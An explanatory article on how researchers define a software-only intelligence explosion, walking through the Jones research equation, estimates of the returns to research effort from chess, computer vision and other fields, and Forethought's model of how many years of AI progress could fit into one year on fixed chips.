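# How researchers define a software-only intelligence explosion, and what evidence counts under each definition

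## What a software-only intelligence explosion is, and the quantities used to describe it

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), two of the organisation's researchers discuss whether AI could rapidly make itself smarter "without any new chips or data centres". The prospect worries people who work on AI policy, partly because most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. For example, governments would track chips or require safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that fast software progress would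 make such thresholds outdated.

Researchers agree on that short description, but they disagree about what has to accelerate, by how much and for how long. They therefore also disagree about which evidence is relevant.

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

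Good's premises, if true, imply a series of ever better machines, but they don't imply anything about the time between one machine and the next. If the second machine works twice as fast as the first but faces a design problem three times as hard, the third machine takes 1.5 times as long to arrive as the second did. If the pattern holds, the fourth takes longer still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good directly, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the loop.

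Ideas tend to get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more research labour over time. AI research has also used up some gains that can be made only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Whether the designers of AI improve faster than the problems get harder is therefore a quantitative question, and most of the definitions are attempts to specify which quantity answers it.

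### Chips and software

AI developers can add computing power ("compute") by buying more or better chips, or they can get more out of the compute they have. Anything that does the latter counts as software, including a neural network's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a job in stages. Chan and colleagues also count better management of the research.

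Researchers use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, to measure chips and software on one scale. A method that trains a model to the same standard with half the computation doubles effective compute for training without adding chips. A method that halves the computation needed to run a finished model doubles effective compute for running models, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. Effective compute for training and for running models can grow at different rates.

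Efficiency gains are easy to express as doublings of software. Advances that let a system do things no earlier system could do with any amount of compute are harder to convert into doublings. Forethought defines a new capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition makes the counting consistent but doesn't provide a way to measure the gain in practice.

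Good's argument did not depend on where the improvements come from, and software is only one possible source. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also describe a chip technology loop, in which AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and a chip production loop, in which robots build more factories and more chips. The delays in these loops differ greatly. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which takes around three months. In the chip technology loop, factories have to adopt the better designs and then need many months to produce a large stock of chips. In the chip production loop, a new factory takes years to build. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a loop through the wider economy, where higher output pays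 for further research.

In a software-only intelligence explosion, the software loop is enough by itself to cause the explosion. If it isn't enough, software and chip design together might still cause one, or those two plus chip production. Evidence against a software-only explosion is therefore not evidence against intelligence explosions in general.

Forethought expects hardware to keep growing after AI has automated AI research, but holds the stock of chips fixed to see what software could do alone. Tadepalli makes the assumption for a more practical reason, because new compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods people worry about. The historical record of software progress comes from years in which compute was growing fast, so researchers have to infer what would happen without that growth.

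### What "fixed compute" can mean

AI companies use their chips for at least four things: training new models, running experiments, running trained models that do research (the "AI researchers" of this literature), and running models for paying customers. Experiments test research ideas, often on smaller models, before the company commits to a full training run. Running a trained model, as in the last two uses, is called inference.

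A company with 100 chips might use 20 to train its next model, 40 to run experiments, 10 to run AI researchers and 30 to serve customers. If it moves 20 chips from customers to experiments, compute for experiments rises by half while the total stays the same. Someone who defines a software-only intelligence explosion by a fixed total stock of chips would count any progress that follows as software-only, but someone who requires fixed compute for experiments would say that an outside input had grown.

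Researchers mean different things by "compute". In Tadepalli's model, it means only inference compute for AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for training, for experiments and for AI researchers as separate inputs, any of which might become the bottleneck. Forethought relies on moving chips between uses, because training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips can afterwards run a very large number of copies of it as the new research workforce.

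The distinction matters because the final training run, which outsiders hear most about, can be a small part of the total. The research group Epoch AI attributed most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, and only a minor share to the training runs behind released models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts the chips that developers use rather than the chips they own. A developer could rent more compute for its researchers even in a year when the world made no new chips.

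### The research equation

Most of the mathematical work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, which includes human labour, AI labour and, in some models, compute for experiments. The constant δ scales how much progress a given effort yields at a given level of software.

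The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for the loss from working in parallel. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, but when λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains the loss by comparing research with manufacturing. A second factory that does the same work as the first doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces another copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing.

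Trammell also thinks the equation understates this loss. In the equation, a large enough R produces any rate of progress, however small λ is. But no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement before the next one can build on it. Trammell would add a limit on how much effort researchers can usefully apply at one time, which would rise as tools for dividing and recombining work improve. AI researchers may start with a higher limit than people, since new copies can begin with identical knowledge and share their records without years of training. The objection still matters, because automation could expand the research workforce far beyond any past level, and a value of λ estimated from human research may not apply at that scale.

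The exponent 1−β carries Good's missing step. It is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If research effort stays the same and β (beta) is above zero, the growth rate falls as software improves. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate when β is 1 and cuts it by about 29% when β is 0.5. Ideas get harder to find in the sense that each 10% improvement takes more effort than the one before. Steady growth then requires ever more research effort, which in the past meant ever more people.

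So far the equation has no AI researchers in it. They enter through R. In the simplest version, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out, AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour equals a fixed stock of compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI runs on it. Putting R = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now enlarges the research workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which subtracts β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and the growth rate keeps rising. If β is larger, the growth rate falls, even with AI doing all of the research.

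A stands for different things in different researchers' versions of the same equation, and those things can improve at different speeds. In Ord's version, A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, so the quantity of AI labour explodes, and Ord remarks that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion". Cunningham and colleagues use A for the efficiency of training. Tadepalli uses it for a general level of technology with no natural unit.

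### Slowing, exponential and faster than exponential

In Forethought's toy model of the three patterns of growth, one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. The next doubling needs more papers than the last, and how many more determines which pattern growth follows.

| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Months until the tenth doubling is complete |
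|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | about 227 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | about 7.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take nearly nineteen years. In the middle row, the difficulty and the workforce grow at the same rate, so growth is exponential. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the equation, λ is 1 in every row (there is no loss from parallel work), and β is about 1.58 in the top row, exactly 1 in the middle row and about 0.58 in the bottom row.

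Progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, and λ is 0.5. Progress becomes ten times faster. If β is larger than λ, it then starts to slow, but it may stay well above the old pace for a long time. Davidson and colleagues would call such a jump an intelligence explosion if it is big enough. It would not qualify under a definition that requires continuing acceleration.

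The doubling times in the bottom row (2 months, 1.5, 1.125 and so on) add up to less than 8 months, however many are included. The tenth doubling takes four or five days, the twentieth about six hours and the thirtieth about twenty minutes. Infinitely many doublings fit within the 8 months, so the model reaches infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call the date at which this happens a singularity.

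Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity. Software can presumably get only so much out of a given stock of chips, and growth would level off as it approached that limit, unless a shortage of training data or flaws in the starting system stopped it earlier. A singularity in the equation is best read as a sign that the equation must stop being accurate before the date of the singularity. The equation could still describe a large part of the growth. If the limit were a thousand times the starting level, the toy model would reach it in seven and a half months, and what happened to the later doublings would hardly matter.

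The time the loop takes to produce the next improved system, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits growth. If a generation always takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so software cannot reach infinity (a singularity) however large the steps become, but it can still grow faster than any exponential. In the simple equation, any exponent above 1 gives both acceleration and a singularity, and in Tadepalli's model the two also occur under the same conditions. Ord's version is more realistic on this point, since training a model takes time. Ord thinks it plausible that growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles into a very fast exponential once the generation time stops shrinking, and finally levels off.

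The choice of scale can also change the pattern. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is essentially the logarithm of those odds. Whether progress is "faster than exponential" therefore depends on the measure, and two researchers using different measures can disagree about it while looking at the same systems. Some measures can even reach infinity while ability remains limited. The average time an AI system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test, though it may still be poor at everything else.

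### Five ways to define the explosion

One definition requires software to double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number of doublings is called the returns to research effort. Under another definition, an explosion is under way when software makes several years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, within a single year and without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the strength of the feedback loop from AI capability to AI research, and call acceleration self-sustaining when the loop keeps progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. Tadepalli requires two conditions, one on how fast AI takes over the remaining research tasks and one on how fast AI labour becomes cheaper. Other researchers use a milestone, threshold or outcome, such as AI being able to do every task in AI research without human labour.

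## Defined by the returns to research effort

Most published numbers on a software-only intelligence explosion are estimates of the returns to research effort, written r. In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done in a field so far. If a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work, its cumulative effort doubles after another 1,000. If r is 2, software doubles twice over those additional researcher-years, a fourfold gain.

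The definition of the explosion also assumes that AI does every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then accelerates if and only if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Where the threshold of 1 comes from

In the research equation, the growth rate of software is δ R^λ A^(−β), where λ reflects the loss from parallel work and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose effort and software have both grown at steady rates for many years. Since the growth rate of software hasn't changed, R^λ A^(−β) must have stayed constant, with the rise in effort exactly offsetting the rise in difficulty. This requires

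λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R) = λ/β

When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so this ratio is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates under Ord's condition if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. The condition relies on research effort growing in proportion to software. That holds if software progress makes AI cheaper to run. If progress instead makes training more efficient, the developer gets better AI researchers rather than more of them, and effort keeps pace with software only if the extra capability is worth as much as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially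 questionable.

Here are two examples in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days:

| | r = 2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.19 times |
| Days taken by the first five doublings | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 |
| Days until the tenth doubling is complete | about 99 | about 738 |

The right-hand column would not count as an explosion, yet software improves 64-fold in less than ten months. Forethought similarly finds that an r of 0.7 gives about a 30-fold gain in a little under a year. It very roughly compares that gain with the yearly improvement in the leading AI systems of 2025 from chips and software together. So a policymaker can't tell from r alone how much progress to expect. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has separate parameters for the initial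 speed-up when AI takes over the research and for the distance to the limits of software.

The value of r also doesn't determine how quickly the pace changes. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long.

An equivalent test uses only labour. Suppose a company's chips supply 100 units of AI research labour, and better software adds 10 units a month. Later, further software improvements let the same chips supply 200 units. If labour now grows by more than 20 units a month, the growth rate has risen above 10% a month and progress is accelerating. In the equation, this doubling multiplies dA/dt by 2^(1+λ−β), which is more than 2 exactly when λ exceeds β.

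The labour doubled here because the software improved. If the company had instead doubled its labour by hiring, with the software unchanged, dA/dt would have risen by a factor of 2^λ, which is at most 2 when λ is at most 1. Asking researchers how much faster they would progress with twice as many colleagues therefore gives information about λ but can't show whether r is above 1.

### Why r might be constant, and what could break the rule

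The definition is most useful if each doubling of effort keeps producing roughly the same number of software doublings. Forethought argues theoretically that this holds because a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. Researchers solve the easy ones first, so steady progress requires effort to grow exponentially. Forethought also points to experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar panels and transistors have followed such curves for decades. However, these curves relate cost to production rather than to research, and Forethought lists the assumed relationship as one of the more plausible places for a mistake in its analysis.

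r can't stay constant forever, since it would be zero at the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. Forethought sees no good reason to think that limit is only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research. It argues that humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that those AI systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a person's brain uses by adulthood. These arguments suggest there is room for improvement, but they don't show how fast r would fall as AI improves.

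The "if and only if" could also fail because the time needed to train each generation could keep progress from accelerating even when r is above 1. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the system. This leaves less of the software progress for improving the system, and Chan and colleagues think it unclear how far such workarounds can go.

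### Estimating r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the time research effort takes to double by the time software takes to double. If effort doubles every 12 months and software every 8, r is 1.5. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method and compare it with more careful statistical methods.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength into the reduction in computation needed to play equally well, and measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive estimate of r is about 2.4. They then fitted the research equation to 255 observations of the engine's strength, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020,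 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The fitted r was 0.83.

The same data therefore imply acceleration under one method and a slowdown under the other. The naive method works when effort and software have both settled into steady growth, or when effort has risen continuously and λ is large. λ was only about 0.39 in the chess data. The fitted value is the better estimate, but its standard error is 0.15, so an r of 1 is little more than one standard error away.

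Another weakness of the chess estimate as evidence about AI labour is that a test mostly takes computer time. The estimate may therefore describe the returns to running more experiments better than the returns to having more researchers, and a fixed stock of chips would limit the experiments.

For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in the field. One growth rate can't determine all the unknowns in the equation, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. For computer vision, this narrowed their 90% interval for r from about 0.03–37.5 to 0.8–2.4. With so little data, nobody can check whether the equation fits the field at all.

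Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

| Field | Software data | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Average rate, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
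| Computer vision | Average rate, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Average rate, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | Average rate, 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models | Estimated rates of progress | Authors | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73 to 2.09; 0.38 to 2.71; 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues |
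| AI software, with compute still growing | Judgement from several fields | Mixed | 1 to 4 | Best-guess range | Forethought |
| AI software, with chips fixed | The same, adjusted downward | Mixed | 0.5 to 2 | Best-guess range | Forethought |

(The single ranges in the rows that use author counts are 90% intervals, as are the three separate ranges from Ho and Whitfill.)

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only SAT solvers and language models have intervals entirely above 1. The SAT result is weaker than its interval suggests because Erdil and colleagues took the rate of progress from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and combined it with the traditional two-year doubling time for chips. The language-model estimate, about 1.9, is more relevant because language models are the most likely basis for automated AI research. But most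 of these estimates use the same equation and measure effort by counting authors, so if author counts are misleading, agreement between the fields adds little support.

Estimates of r vary even more outside software. Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 for productivity in the whole US economy. Forethought mentions earlier estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for the graphics chips that AI uses, though it thinks these may be too high. An r above 1 would therefore not be unique to AI software, but r varies too much across technologies for researchers to assume a general value if the AI data turned out to be bad.

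Chan and colleagues also use these estimates to predict the speed of an explosion. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed it.

This prediction is less certain than the estimate of r behind it. It uses an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster. That would mean working in parallel makes each researcher more productive rather than less. Erdil and colleagues explain that when effort and software both grow exponentially, the data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not the two values separately. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5.

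### Adding post-training and new capabilities

Most of these estimates cover only training efficiency, so Forethought adjusts them upward. It first accounts for fine-tuning, scaffolding and ways to make models run faster, because these gains multiply with those from better training algorithms. Suppose doubling research effort doubles training efficiency 1.4 times, and work on post-training adds another 1.4 doublings. Software has then doubled 2.8 times, so r is 2.8 instead of 1.4.

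Forethought thinks gains from post-training might raise r by up to a factor of two. Individual post-training methods have often been worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, though only in particular domains. The adjustment also assumes that research effort on post-training has grown no faster than effort on training algorithms. If it has grown faster, part of the extra progress came from extra effort, and r should rise by less.

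The other upward adjustment is for new capabilities. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model instead of an equally good, cheaper one, and the better model may contribute more to research than twice as many copies of the old one. Forethought thinks this could plausibly raise r by another factor of two. It argues that AI has become economically important mainly because it can do new things, and that developers are generally more excited about better models than about cheaper versions of existing ones. But this is evidence about usefulness in general, and the definition needs a value for AI research, where a capability that attracts many customers may be of little use.

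Applying both adjustments in full to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 would give 5.6. Forethought's best guess is about 1 to 4, which it then lowers to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments and could make the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. The geometric midpoint of the final range is 1. Forethought still considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene.

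### What counts as evidence

Under this definition, the most useful evidence is a long record of software efficiency alongside a record of research effort in the same field. The estimate of r would fall if effort turned out to have grown faster than researchers thought, and rise if software turned out to have improved faster. The software side of this calculation is also in dispute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data instead of new algorithms.

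Evidence that AI is already making researchers more productive is not direct evidence about r. If AI tools double every researcher's output, research effort doubles, but r measures how much software improves as a result. The value of r could be 0.5 or 3 whether a company reports enormous uplift or none.

However, uplift can distort the measurement of r. If a company doubles its staff in a year while AI tools double each person's research output, effort quadruples, which is two doublings. If software doubles three times that year, r is about 1.5, but counting only staff would give 3. As AI does more of the work, headcount will become a worse measure of effort and will tend to make r look too high.

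The definition also leaves out when full automation will happen. Estimates of r for hardware are high, for example, but chips improved rapidly for decades without an explosion because better chips did not enlarge the research workforce in proportion. The date of automation can still affect r. If easy improvements are running out, r will be lower the longer automation takes, so Forethought considers an explosion more likely if automation comes soon. Tadepalli keeps the threshold of 1 but applies it to a broader quantity, r*, which also accounts for the tasks that only humans can do.

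### Applying human data to AI researchers

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. Applying them to AI labour requires assuming that doubling measured software efficiency produces the equivalent of twice as many researchers.

If AI research labour grows in proportion to A^c instead of A, the condition for acceleration becomes c × r > 1. With computer vision's r of 1.4, progress accelerates only if c is above about 0.71. If a doubling of training efficiency adds half a doubling of effective labour, c is 0.5 and the product is 0.7, so progress slows. If it adds two doublings, the product is 2.8 and progress accelerates.

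Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to convert training efficiency into an effective number of researchers. Forethought's definition avoids this problem by measuring software in units of AI's total cognitive output, which automatically makes c equal to 1. But the historical data measure training efficiency, so any estimate of r based on them has the same uncertainty. That uncertainty could easily be large enough to move the estimate across the threshold in either direction.

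AI labour may be worth more than we would estimate from data on human researchers. Historically, fields expanded their research effort mostly by adding people, who often duplicated one another's work, whereas AI researchers could also become faster. With a λ of 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but quadrupling their speed could quadruple it, provided their experiments kept up. Quality may matter too. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

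Author counts can mismeasure research effort even when humans do all the research. In computer vision, software efficiency doubled about every nine months, and the naive estimate of 1.45 for r implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. True research effort may have grown more slowly than that, because newcomers may have been less productive on average than the people already in the field. If effort doubled every 20 months, r would be about 2.2. It is also possible that better tools made each researcher more productive, so that effort grew faster than the author count. If it doubled every eight months, r would be about 0.9.

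Researchers also have to decide whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is young, a count of only its specialists can grow much faster than one that includes neighbouring fields, because it starts from a smaller base. That faster growth gives a lower r. A broad count carries the opposite risk of making r too high. Forethought estimates an r of about 4 for algorithms in general by comparing a 28% yearly improvement in the median type of algorithm with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, though most programmers don't try to invent faster algorithms. Forethought advises taking that estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

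A more basic difficulty is showing that the researchers caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues examined US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found that productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 yearly observations contained about as much information as three for separating λ from β. They couldn't statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect. The chess data did show an effect, but Erdil and colleagues caution that people may put more work into a project when it looks promising, and the same could have happened in AI. If progress attracted researchers more than researchers caused progress, dividing one growth rate by the other could give an r well above 1 even though doubling the workforce would achieve little.

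Full automation would also take the equation far outside the conditions economists have tested, mostly growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If Trammell is right about the limit on parallel work, a workforce growing this fast could produce far less than the historical r implies.

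## Defined by years of progress gained in one year without new chips

Progress may accelerate without getting very far within a year, so a government preparing for an explosion would want to know how much progress to expect. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published in August 2025, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year if developers got no new chips. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. All four estimates assume that AI has already fully automated AI research.

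Chan and colleagues similarly define an intelligence explosion as the arrival, within months or less, of advances that would otherwise take years. They don't set a number of years, and they leave a precise test to future work.

### What counts as a year

The "years" are years of total progress, from chips and software together, at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume that chips and software each contributed half of that progress, so six years' worth of software progress alone counts as three years of total progress. If software had contributed only a third, the same six years would count as two.

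Davidson and Houlden also assume that software had been doubling every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten that to six months to allow for fine-tuning and other work after the main training run, and then halve it to count the value of new capabilities for research. Software thus doubles four times in an ordinary year, and eight doublings make one year of total progress. Three years of progress take 24 doublings, and ten years take 80.

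Three years of progress is the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Effective training compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years corresponds to a 1,000-fold increase. In this scenario, that increase has to come entirely from software.

### The model step by step

The simulation starts when a developer replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally skilled AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Software progress jumps at once. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months. After that, a simple rule sets the length of every doubling:

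next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research effort, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the AI workforce doubles. With an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limit, so progress that accelerates at first must slow down later.

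With all the parameters at their medians, r falls below 1 after about 15 doublings, when a doubling takes about nine days. Progress then slows, and by the end of the first year there have been about 35 doublings, or nearly four and a half years of total progress. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges below. Their odds are the shares of runs that passed each mark. The last column shows the years of total progress made in the first year, calculated by the same rules, as one parameter moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their medians.

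| Parameter | Range (median) | Main basis | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 (8) | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model | about 1 to 6.5 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | Computer vision data with five adjustments | about 1 to 11 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | Assumed losses from duplication and limited experiments | about 4 to 4.5 |
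| Distance to the limits of software, in years of total progress | 6 to 16 (11) | Comparison with human learning | about 3.5 to 5 |

The result depends mostly on r and the initial speed-up. Here p hardly matters because r stays fairly close to 1 for most of the median run, so doubling times change slowly whatever p is. p matters more when r is far from 1.

**The initial speed-up.** Some evidence comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine the same workforce of 30 fast copies per person. One researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, while another expected 60 years to take three. All five gave at least one answer that implies progress three or more times as fast.

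The interviewers told the researchers that compute for experiments and training would keep growing as before, and that the AI copies would have their own compute on top. Davidson and Houlden use the answers in a model where compute doesn't grow at all, so the answers are probably too high for their purpose. Even with growing compute, most interviewees named the compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. The answers also combine the initial jump with what happens afterwards. One researcher thought three years of progress would take under four months but ten years would take three or four years, which implies a severe slowdown after a very fast start.

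Davidson and Houlden also collected other estimates. Asking researchers about the total gain suggested a factor of 10, and asking about each source of improvement separately suggested 28. Another survey question, about how much less each researcher would achieve with less compute, led to an estimate of 21. The *AI 2027* scenario forecast gave 5 for an AI that surpasses people only at coding and 417 for one that surpasses them at AI research generally.

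Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model has progress speeding up by a factor of 15. It treats labour and experiments as equally important, so making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only about 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden then chose a median of 8, well below most of these figures, because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

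Davidson and Houlden estimate r, the returns to research, by starting from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and putting numbers on the adjustments in Forethought's earlier analysis. New capabilities raise r to 2.8, and post-training work raises it to about 4. Fixed compute for experiments then lowers it to 3, and a fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. The hardware adjustment relies on OpenAI's record of the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition, which leaves out most gains that depend on larger hardware. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of nine. The last adjustment lowers r to 1.2, on the assumption that returns will have worsened by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

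Small changes in these steps can move r across the threshold of 1. For instance, the factor of two for new capabilities is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Leaving the other steps unchanged, the final r is 1.02 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors with a range from a third of the median to three times the median, and about 58% of the draws from it are above 1.

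The parallel labour exponent, p, is the product of two assumed values, 0.6 for the loss from duplicated work and 0.5 for the share of software progress that comes from labour instead of experiments. A p of 0.3 means that doubling the AI workforce makes progress about 23% faster. The calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments, however large the workforce becomes. Some researchers dispute this assumption.

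### How far software could improve

The limit on software is the least certain of the four parameters. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two stages, using human learning as a halfway point.

One estimate assumes that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28. If that AI is about as good as a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's learning. Both figures are very uncertain, so the estimate allows for a gap anywhere from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000,000.

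They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
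| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap and partly because 14 seemed extremely high. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at a tenfold gain per year.

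The largest item in the list depends on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which researchers at DeepMind derived from language models in 2022. Under this rule, a model should learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. If the rule held for brains, a much smaller brain that learned for much longer could perform as well with far less computation. On Forethought's podcast, James Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a completely different rule, but they think it very plausible that people don't live long enough to make full use of their brains.

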